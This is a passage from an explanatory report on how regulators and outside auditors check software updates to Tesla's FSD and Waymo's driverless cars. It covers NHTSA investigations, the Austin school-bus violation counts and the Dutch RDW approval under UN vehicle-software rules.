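In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, the car ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane, and some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

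NHTSA accepts Tesla's position that the driver remains responsible, but is examining whether the driver has enough time to intervene. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. A driver who had watched it stop would have had little reason to expect that.

Another group of reports involves cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. NHTSA counted four crash reports, six complaints and one media report in this group. Going straight from a turn-only lane is also one of the four problems in the February 2023 recall.

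The 2023 update may never have removed the behaviour, or a later release may have brought it back. The behaviour could also have become rarer per kilometre while the number of cars with FSD grew, since the 2025 investigation covers about eight times as many vehicles as the recall did. The incident reports aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It could be possible to do so by driving the same marked junctions with the last version before the recall, the first version with the remedy and a current one, provided that Tesla has kept the old versions and a car that can run them.

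NHTSA sought some of the necessary records in December 2025, when complaints had risen from 44 to 62. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked which FSD version was installed at the time of each incident, which version of the map the car had for that place, and whether the car's perception conflicted with the map. For each relevant software change, it asked how much the change had reduced violations or was expected to reduce them, and whether Tesla planned a recall.

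The map version matters because Tesla may have fixed a fault at a junction in Joppa, Maryland, by correcting the map. Several incidents happened there, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since addressed it, but doesn't say how. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the car might now stop at Joppa but still run a red light at a junction with the same layout in Ohio. Retraining could help at both junctions, but it could also change how the car drives elsewhere. A test at Joppa would give the same result in either case, so an auditor would need to test similar junctions that did not prompt the fix.

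### Poor visibility and an update of uncertain reach

FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and introduced software to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the cameras' view. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA opened an investigation and described the defect broadly as a failure of the system's controls to "react appropriately". When the agency upgraded the case in March 2026, it narrowed the description to a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

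NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for review. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

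Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. This is a much stronger claim than possibly affecting three of nine crashes, although glare caused only some of the visibility problems and the two statements may concern different software.

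NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, shows what evidence would help settle this. For each crash, the agency asked for the FSD version and whether particular updates were installed. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, then to warn the driver, and then to disengage.

An auditor can compare these intervals across versions. Suppose the cameras lose a stopped lorry in glare four seconds before impact. An update that moves the warning from half a second to three seconds before impact gives the driver a reasonable chance to brake. But a detector that warns earlier may also warn more often when nothing is wrong, and drivers could learn to ignore it. The auditor should therefore also measure unnecessary warnings over ordinary drives.

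NHTSA had also noticed that Tesla's internal documents often used "regressions" as a measure of performance. It asked Tesla to define the term, to say whether the definition had changed, and to provide comparisons between versions. If Tesla changed what it counts as a regression, two releases with the same number of regressions may not be equally good. The request implies that Tesla has at least some of the records an auditor would want, even though the public can't see them.

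### What outsiders can see

Federal crash reports should connect particular crashes to particular software versions. The federal reporting order requires a company to report certain crashes within one or five days of learning about them. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crash, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD crash data*. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports make updates harder to check, because several newer versions may have replaced the faulty one before anyone outside the company learns of the crash.

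NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but manufacturers can claim confidentiality for the software version and the written account of what happened, and Tesla has often done so. A researcher could try to infer the version from the date of the crash, but this is unreliable during a gradual release. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep its answers to the agency's letters confidential, and the public then gets a redacted copy. NHTSA's conclusion about an update could therefore be well supported and still be impossible for anyone outside the agency to check.

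Release notes, such as those that mentioned tailgating in version 14.3.1, can help a researcher decide what to measure before and after a release. But neither those notes nor the 2023 recall report lists anything that got worse. In a recall, Tesla must at least tell NHTSA how many cars have received the remedy.

Tesla also publishes American safety figures that compare how far its cars travel between crashes with and without its systems engaged. They have the same weaknesses as its European figures. Another reason to doubt them is that Tesla told NHTSA, in the visibility investigation, that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

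Suppose cars crash 100 times with FSD and 100 times under manual control over the same distance. If Tesla identifies 75 of the FSD crashes and 95 of the manual ones, FSD will appear to have 21% fewer crashes when there is no difference. NHTSA did not say that the gap affected Tesla's published figures, but a researcher would need to know how many crashes Tesla misses in each group before relying on those figures.

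Outsiders can also petition NHTSA to investigate. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* describes a September 2026 petition about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. The petition is based on three videos from social media and four incidents in the agency's count. NHTSA estimates that it covers about 1,000 vehicles, but Tesla does not disclose how many robotaxis it operates. The agency has 120 days to decide whether to open an investigation, and Tesla could update the software several times in that period. If a robotaxi then passed a school at the correct speed, NHTSA would need to test the software version in the videos to tell whether the petitioner had been wrong or an update had fixed the problem.

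## Waymo and the stopped school buses: checking whether an update worked

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in every American state. Waymo changed the software in November and filed a recall in December. Every school bus in Austin, Texas, carries cameras that record vehicles passing it, so outsiders had an independent way to count illegal passes before and after the fix, which they had lacked for Tesla's recalls. A year later, it was still unclear whether the fix had worked.

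### An old feature and a new prediction method

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

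The features had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases. An auditor who tested only the new prediction method might have missed the fault, because it came from how the two parts worked together. Finding it required testing the whole system beside a stopped bus and running the test long enough for the car to start moving again.

The recall report does not say whether the prediction method is a trained network, a set of written rules or a mixture. Its description of the remedy does not settle this either, stating that the new software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying still for a school bus. The public filing therefore does not show whether an auditor could check the fix by reading a changed rule or would have to test a retrained model with different buses, lighting and traffic.

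Waymo's own monitoring did detect the change. The first event Waymo later tied to the fault was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out.

### How Waymo released the fix

In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo says it tests improvements in simulation, grades them with its Critic models, and releases a version only when it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. It presents the evidence for that judgement as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

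According to the recall report, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to send out the fix without waiting for the next regular release. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", the company installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. Its Safety Board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated.

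The report doesn't describe the validation. An auditor would want to know how many school-bus scenes Waymo used, how many the old version failed, and what result the new version had to achieve.

### Cameras that Waymo did not control

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car.

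The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to search its own footage. An assistant chief of the district's police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Software picks out possible violations, a contractor's staff discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation.

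These cameras record a violation even if the car that commits it never recognises the bus. Unlike takeover counts, they also give roughly stable exposure, because the buses cover much the same routes every school day. Exposure could still change if Waymo put more cars on the road or served more neighbourhoods. The same cameras also record human drivers, so an auditor could use human drivers' weekly violations to check whether the contractor had become stricter or buses were making more stops.

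On November 20, Austin ISD sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The letter reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

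The later dates in the table below come from several sources. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes the violation on December 1, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists the next four. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations, adds one on January 14 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports the March incident, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the latest finding.

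| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19, 2025 | The school year starts in Austin |
| Mid-September | Waymo's August 20 release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later ties to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix; Austin ISD counts five more violations, the last on November 14 |
| December 1 | A car passes a bus whose red lights have been flashing for nearly a minute |
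| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |
| December 11, 13 and 19 | Three more violations in Austin |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Two more violations in Austin |
| January 23 | NTSB announces its investigation |
| March 25 | Another violation in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query and reports that most incidents came after the fix |

### Violations per school week

The dates allow a rough before-and-after comparison. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives August 19 as the first day of school. The count of school weeks below leaves out three weeks of assumed holidays, one at Thanksgiving and two in winter.

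| Period | School weeks | Violations | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix (August 19 to November 4) | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| During installation (November 5 to 17) | 1.8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| After the fix (November 18 to January 14) | 5.4 | 6 | 1.1 |

The counts could be off by one or two. The dated violations up to January 12 add up to 24, which matches the district's total in mid-January. But two weeks later, Blad (2026) reported 23 in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. One of the violation dates, December 13, was a Saturday, so either a bus was running a weekend trip or the date is wrong.

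The violation rate fell by about 13% after the fix. With so few violations, the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to more than a doubling. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the Austin counts neither support nor refute that claim.

If the update had stopped the violations completely, three school weeks of camera footage without a violation would have been good evidence of this, because at the old rate that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the update had only halved the rate, it would have taken about 16 school weeks to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, even with the old rate known exactly.

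Some or all of the cars involved in the five violations during installation may not have received the update yet. Waymo attributes a citation as late as November 14 to the original fault, which suggests the car involved was still running the old software. Austin ISD concluded from the five violations that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", but it could not have known this without a record of which version each car was running. NHTSA asked Waymo for that record in December.

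Installing the fix in stages couldn't have shown whether it worked, either. Even if every car had kept the old software, the expected number of violations in Austin during that period would have been only two or three.

### Which violations the update was meant to stop

The comparison also counts violations that the update may not have been meant to prevent. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14. Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations from August 19 to November 14, so at least seven either had another cause or had a link to the fault that Waymo had not identified. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, months before the faulty release.

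Suppose the seven Austin violations had other causes, and these causes continued at the same rate after November 17. A fix that completely removed the fault would leave about three violations over the next 5.4 school weeks, and six or more would occur by chance about one time in 12. So the fix could have worked exactly as Waymo described while children getting off buses in Austin were hardly any safer.

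The incident on January 12 shows how this could happen. According to the NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out. The car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles, and nobody crashed.

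The software had stopped correctly, so a test that ended there would have recorded a success. To find this failure, an auditor would have to test what the car does when the remote assistant is wrong, and examine what assistants see on their screens and how long they have to answer. For this reason, NHTSA's request covers systems outside the car, and the agency asks when a remote assistant may let a car proceed past a stopped bus.

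For each incident, NHTSA also asked for video, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. These could show whether the car had again decided that it was in the bus's way, which would mean the remedy had failed. If the car had instead failed to recognise the flashing lights, it would need a different fix.

In early December, the district gave Waymo four hours in a car park with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and later said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was also studying how its cars recognise bus signals, which is a separate problem from the one in the recall report. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed.

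### What the recall query adds

NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most incidents came after the fix, but this could be true even if the fix reduced the weekly rate, because the period after it is much longer. Suppose the incidents came from a single school year, with 13 school weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix and 24 afterwards. If the weekly rate had fallen by 40%, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have come afterwards. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, reports that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Without that total, outsiders can't calculate a rate.

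Waymo responded that it had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is potentially much stronger evidence of improvement than the figures from December and January. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 25 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November, and chance could not plausibly explain a fall from 25 to zero.

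But the claim comes from Waymo, and a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Even if the improvement is real, it appeared months after the recall remedy, so later software, better instructions for remote assistants or fewer trips near schools could have caused it. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how many times each software version encountered a stopped bus and how many times it passed one. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle.

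### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company also claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries.

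These figures help show whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer, but they are of little use for judging a single release. Suppose a crash record covers three years of steady driving, and a bad release doubles the rate of pedestrian injuries for two months. The overall rate rises by less than 6%, and a 12-fold advantage becomes an 11.4-fold one. The school-bus fault would not have changed the record, because Waymo reports no collisions connected with it. Deaths are too rare to help, since vehicles other than the bus struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023.

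Peña also told CBS News that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and perform better around buses than human drivers do. This could well be true. By mid-January, Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds, compared with 24 for Waymo. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo did better than average as long as its cars made up more than about one in 290 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. Waymo has not published that share for Austin.

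The district's police instead compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. This comparison overstates the contrast, since one person meets far fewer stopped buses than a whole fleet does. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a correction should reach all of them. The district could therefore reasonably expect repeat violations to become rare once Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

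In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company stop operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Waymo kept driving during school hours in Austin. But after California barred it from the state's freeways, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide in November 2026 while it worked on a fix for cars that entered closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

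Suspending service around school buses would have protected children, but the bus cameras would then have had no Waymo cars to record, so nobody could have used them to check the fix. Koopman mentions another option, putting safety drivers back in the cars. The drivers could have stopped a car from passing a bus, and each intervention would have counted as a failure of the new version.

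## Approving a system that will be updated: Tesla in Europe and the rules on vehicle software

NHTSA could act on Tesla's and Waymo's software only after it was on the road. In the European Union, an authority must approve a driver assistance system before customers can use it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's FSD its first European approval on April 10, 2026. By mid-November, RDW had approved two sets of updates to the system, and the second reportedly changed the driving model.

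### A provisional approval

RDW relied on UN Regulation 171 and, for features that the existing rules did not allow, on Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, an exemption for new technology. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets huge breakthrough on European expansion* reports that amendments to Regulation 171 adopted in 2025 allow driver assistance systems to change lanes on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that applicants for the Article 39 exemption must show that the technology offers at least an equivalent level of safety.

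The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, and every other EU country could decide whether to accept it. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that eleven had done so by late November, most recently Italy. To extend the approval to the whole EU, a committee of national experts must support it by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which supports approval, would bring the total to 47.1%. Adding France as well would bring it to 62.4%, which is one state and 2.6 percentage points short.

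The committee discussed the system in June and October but had not voted on it by December 2. After the October discussion, it moved its next meeting from December 1 to December 15, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). The agenda allows for a vote but does not guarantee one. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end, according to the Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

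### What RDW tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. It compared test vehicles running FSD to recent Teslas without it, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

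Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is sensible, because a comparison with all cars would partly measure the difference between new and old cars. But drivers of test vehicles may supervise the system more closely than customers do, which would make the car and driver together look safer than they are in ordinary use.

In its statement on the April approval, RDW wrote that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only the second, weaker claim. RDW has not published its results and says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it, so outsiders can't tell which claim the evidence supports. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (Mannes and Kirkham, 2026, *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving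 tech, records show*).

RDW also said in its June explanation that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with FSD "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant". According to EVwire, Tesla had reported three collisions over 7 million kilometres off motorways in the country, so the term probably leaves out some collisions.

Neither figure is strong evidence about serious harm. Three collisions in 7 million kilometres are compatible with a true rate between 0.09 and 1.25 per million. Even if nobody had died in the 24 million kilometres, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 125 deaths per billion kilometres, which is 25 times the human rate assumed earlier. RDW's tests are therefore more informative about the April version than that version's early record on the road, but the public knows only how many tests there were, not their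 results.

### Tesla's safety figures

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, including claims that FSD was up to 10 times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing, according to DutchNews' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

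The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval. Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that he accepted that people could question the statistics but said the approval had not been based on them. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* reports that RDW denied that Tesla had misled it but confirmed that it had relied partly on Tesla's data.

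Both sides could be right, because RDW could have ignored the claim about 32,000 lives and still approved the system on better evidence. In that case, the quality of Tesla's other data matters. Seven road-safety researchers examined the method of Tesla's European study for Reuters. They criticised its small sample and its use of indirect measures such as hard braking, sharp turns, honking and turn signals, according to UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*. In their view, the data do not prove that FSD prevents crashes or deaths.

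At the rate of 2 crashes per million kilometres assumed earlier, the study's 1.8 million kilometres would produce three or four crashes, too few for a useful comparison. Indirect measures are therefore the practical choice, but they have the same weaknesses as all proxies for crashes. For instance, a network that has learned to signal before every turn would do well on turn signals but could still be slow to notice pedestrians.

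### Pressure on the review

In October, Reuters reported on Tesla's emails with vehicle authorities in seven European countries, obtained through public-records requests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the Dutch emails. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership". In April 2025, Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until it got an hourly account for every RDW employee on the project. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort.

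Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector travelling to watch the tests. RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. Tesla asked for advance notice of specific tests and the names of the safety drivers, and RDW agreed. RDW told Reuters that its dealings with manufacturers do not affect the independence or thoroughness of its assessments.

The emails show that RDW made concessions, but not that it skipped a required test or ignored a bad result. Advance notice may have had a practical purpose, such as getting a car and a trained driver to the right place. But with a learned policy, a developer who knows which junction the inspector will use could add recordings from that junction to the training data, and the car would then pass there without driving any better at similar junctions. An inspector can guard against this by keeping some of the locations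 secret until the day of the test.

In the exchange most relevant to later versions, Tesla objected to a meeting about over-the-air (OTA) updates. An RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the "quality and process for OTA's". RDW may simply have been satisfied with Tesla's procedures for delivering updates, but a reliable delivery process can still install a worse driving policy.

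### The dispute over speeding

Several governments objected to a feature that let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, for example to drive at 45 km/h where the limit was 30. RDW described this speed margin as a way to maintain safety and traffic flow. In July, France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to authorise FSD because a Tesla could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 zone if the surrounding traffic was faster, according to Clubic. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the ability to set it above the limit. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called for rejection in September, according to Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech*. Countries that had approved the system answered that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law.

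A pedestrian association in Brussels tested the system on roads with a 30 km/h limit and found speeding on 55% of the stretches, Clubic reports. There are at least two possible causes. The car may have read the limit correctly and used its margin for exceeding it, or it may have misread the limit. Lowering the margin would fix only the first problem.

On October 6, Germany announced an agreement with Tesla to cap the margin at 10%, and promised to support a quick European approval. RDW approved the change and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, on November 3, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. The association could repeat its test on the same stretches with the margin at zero. If the car still speeds on many of them, the margin was not the main cause of the speeding.

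### Which later versions RDW examines

European Teslas run different software from American ones, and RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable one-to-one. A red-light crash in Texas is therefore a reason to test the European version for the same fault, but not proof that it has it. A good safety record in the United States is also not evidence that the European version is safe. RDW has not said how much of the underlying network the two versions share, which makes it harder to judge how likely a fault is to appear in both.

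Public accounts differ on which updates RDW has to check. In April, Van Nieuwenhoven listed advance checking of updates among the differences from the American version. According to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026), this applies to any "significant" update. According to Reuters' version of the story, which has the same title, it applies to any update. TechCentral.ie goes further, reporting that an authority tests every update before release.

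If Tesla has to submit only "significant" updates, it first decides which updates qualify, and RDW may never learn of a retraining that Tesla considered minor. RDW makes that decision if Tesla has to submit every update.

The two November approvals show what the public learns about an update that RDW has examined. RDW called the first set of changes minor and said the existing approval remained valid. On November 16 it approved stricter driver monitoring, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that the second update also includes comprehensive improvements to the underlying driving model. RDW tested it on its own track and on public roads, and found no negative or unexpected effects.

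| Published change | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Speed margin of at most 10% | Try to set a higher margin, then drive past a speed-limit sign |
| Margin returns to zero at each start | Restart the car and read the setting |
| Hands on the wheel above 130 km/h | Take both hands off at 135 km/h on a test track |
| Earlier warnings to inattentive drivers | Time the warnings in the old and new versions |
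| Improved driving model | No stated behaviour to check |

The last change could affect more of the car's driving than all the others, but its description is the least informative. RDW's finding of no unexpected effects is some reassurance, but how much depends on the number of tests. Suppose the old version makes a certain mistake in 1% of test runs and the new one makes it in 2%. If RDW ran each version 1,000 times, it would expect about 10 mistakes from the old version and 20 from the new one. A standard statistical test at the 5% significance level would detect that difference slightly less than half the time. RDW has not published how many runs it did with the November update or how many of the April tests it repeated.

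Other countries have even less information. RDW informed the ten that had accepted its approval by then, but they had no published comparison between the versions. France has been testing two Teslas since September, so its early results predate both updates. Those results remain useful only if the French engineers recorded the software version and can repeat the important tests on the new one. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the European Commission has confirmed that the system must undergo further safety-related changes before an EU-wide approval.

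### How UN Regulation 156 handles an update

UN Regulation 156 sets general rules for vehicle software updates, whether or not the software includes a learned policy. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

1. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years.
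2. The manufacturer identifies the software that matters for approval. It can give this software an identification number for each regulation concerned, called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation. For Regulation 171 this would be R171SWIN. An inspector can read the number electronically from the car.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it will affect an approved system. It considers whether the update changes anything used to define or approve that system, adds or alters functions, or affects other systems needed for safe driving.
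4. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go to the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval, extend the approval or require more tests. If the result is an extension or a new approval, the identification number must change.
5. The manufacturer checks that the update is compatible with the cars that will receive it and protects it from tampering. For over-the-air updates, it must be able to tell users what will change. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.
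6. The manufacturer keeps records of the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. A register lists the software versions covered by each identification number, with data such as checksums that reveal whether a file has been altered.

IT之家 reports that Tesla released the lower speed margin in software version 2026.39.100 without mentioning it in the release notes. This seems to conflict with the duty to inform users, although Tesla may have told owners in some other way. Owners could also learn of this change from RDW's announcement. If a manufacturer decides that a retraining doesn't need the authority's attention, there may be no announcement, and the release notes may be owners' only source of information.

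### A retrained policy under these rules

The invented left-turn update, which also made the car brake later for pedestrians, shows what these rules can and can't catch.

The manufacturer records the update's purpose as "improve unprotected left turns" and lists the path planner as the affected function. The planner belongs to an approved system, so the manufacturer checks whether the approval still holds. The maximum speed, the driver warnings and the permitted roads have not changed. The new version still stops for the pedestrian in every approval test, although it starts braking half a second later. The manufacturer could conclude in good faith that the update does not affect the approval, and release it without consulting the authority.

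If a car with the new version then hits a pedestrian, the records let an investigator identify the version, confirm from the checksum that nobody altered the file, and ask for the previous version to compare it with. American investigators had to request much of this information from Tesla and Waymo case by case.

But the identification number alone could mislead the investigator. It has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, and this update led to neither. Two cars could therefore show the same R171SWIN and brake differently for the same pedestrian. The investigator would need the register or the checksums to see that the cars run different software, and tests to find out how their driving differs.

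The main gap is in the third step, where Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess the effect of an update but gives no method for measuring changes in behaviour. It does not require the manufacturer to count negative flips, nor does it set a limit on how much later a car may brake before the change counts as affecting the approval. The quality of the assessment for a retrained network therefore depends on which tests the manufacturer chose to run.

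The certificate lets an authority inspect how the manufacturer decides whether a retraining is relevant to approval. The authority could pick ten past retrainings that the manufacturer judged irrelevant and test the versions before and after each one. If several had changed how the car behaves around pedestrians, the procedure would be inadequate even if the paperwork was complete.

### Reports and recordings after approval

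Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to report safety-critical incidents and to report on the system's performance at least once a year (Electrek, 2026). RDW has temporarily required Tesla to report monthly. It can investigate further or impose measures if the data give it reason to. By late November it had not had to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

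Monthly reports are clearly better than annual ones for a system that changes several times a year, since one annual figure could combine many versions. But a monthly figure can still hide a bad update if the manufacturer does not separate the versions. Suppose Tesla updates every car on the 21st of a 30-day month, and the new version doubles the rate of some incident. The month's total would rise by only a third, which could be mistaken for the effect of a busy month or bad weather. Separate counts for the two versions would show the doubling if there were enough incidents to measure it.

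A manufacturer's reports also depend on what the car records. EU law has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. These devices store data such as speed and braking from shortly before, during and after a crash. The data help investigators reconstruct the collision, but they do not include the camera images and planned paths that would show why a learned policy acted as it did. The devices also record nothing when a pedestrian jumps out of the way and there is no crash.

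UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive without constant supervision, requires a separate data storage system to record events such as the lane-keeping system switching on or asking the driver to take over. The software installed at the time of each event must be identifiable, so nobody has to guess the version from the date, as researchers often do with American crash reports.

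A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems would cover vehicles that perform the whole driving task, including robotaxis. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests, data recording, and monitoring and reporting in service. UNECE's vehicle forum scheduled the vote on it for June 2026. A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not have governed any of Tesla's 2026 updates. It also would not cover supervised systems such as Tesla's.

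Even with the draft's reporting duties, authorities would still need data from outside the vehicle, like the footage from Austin's school buses.

### China and Britain

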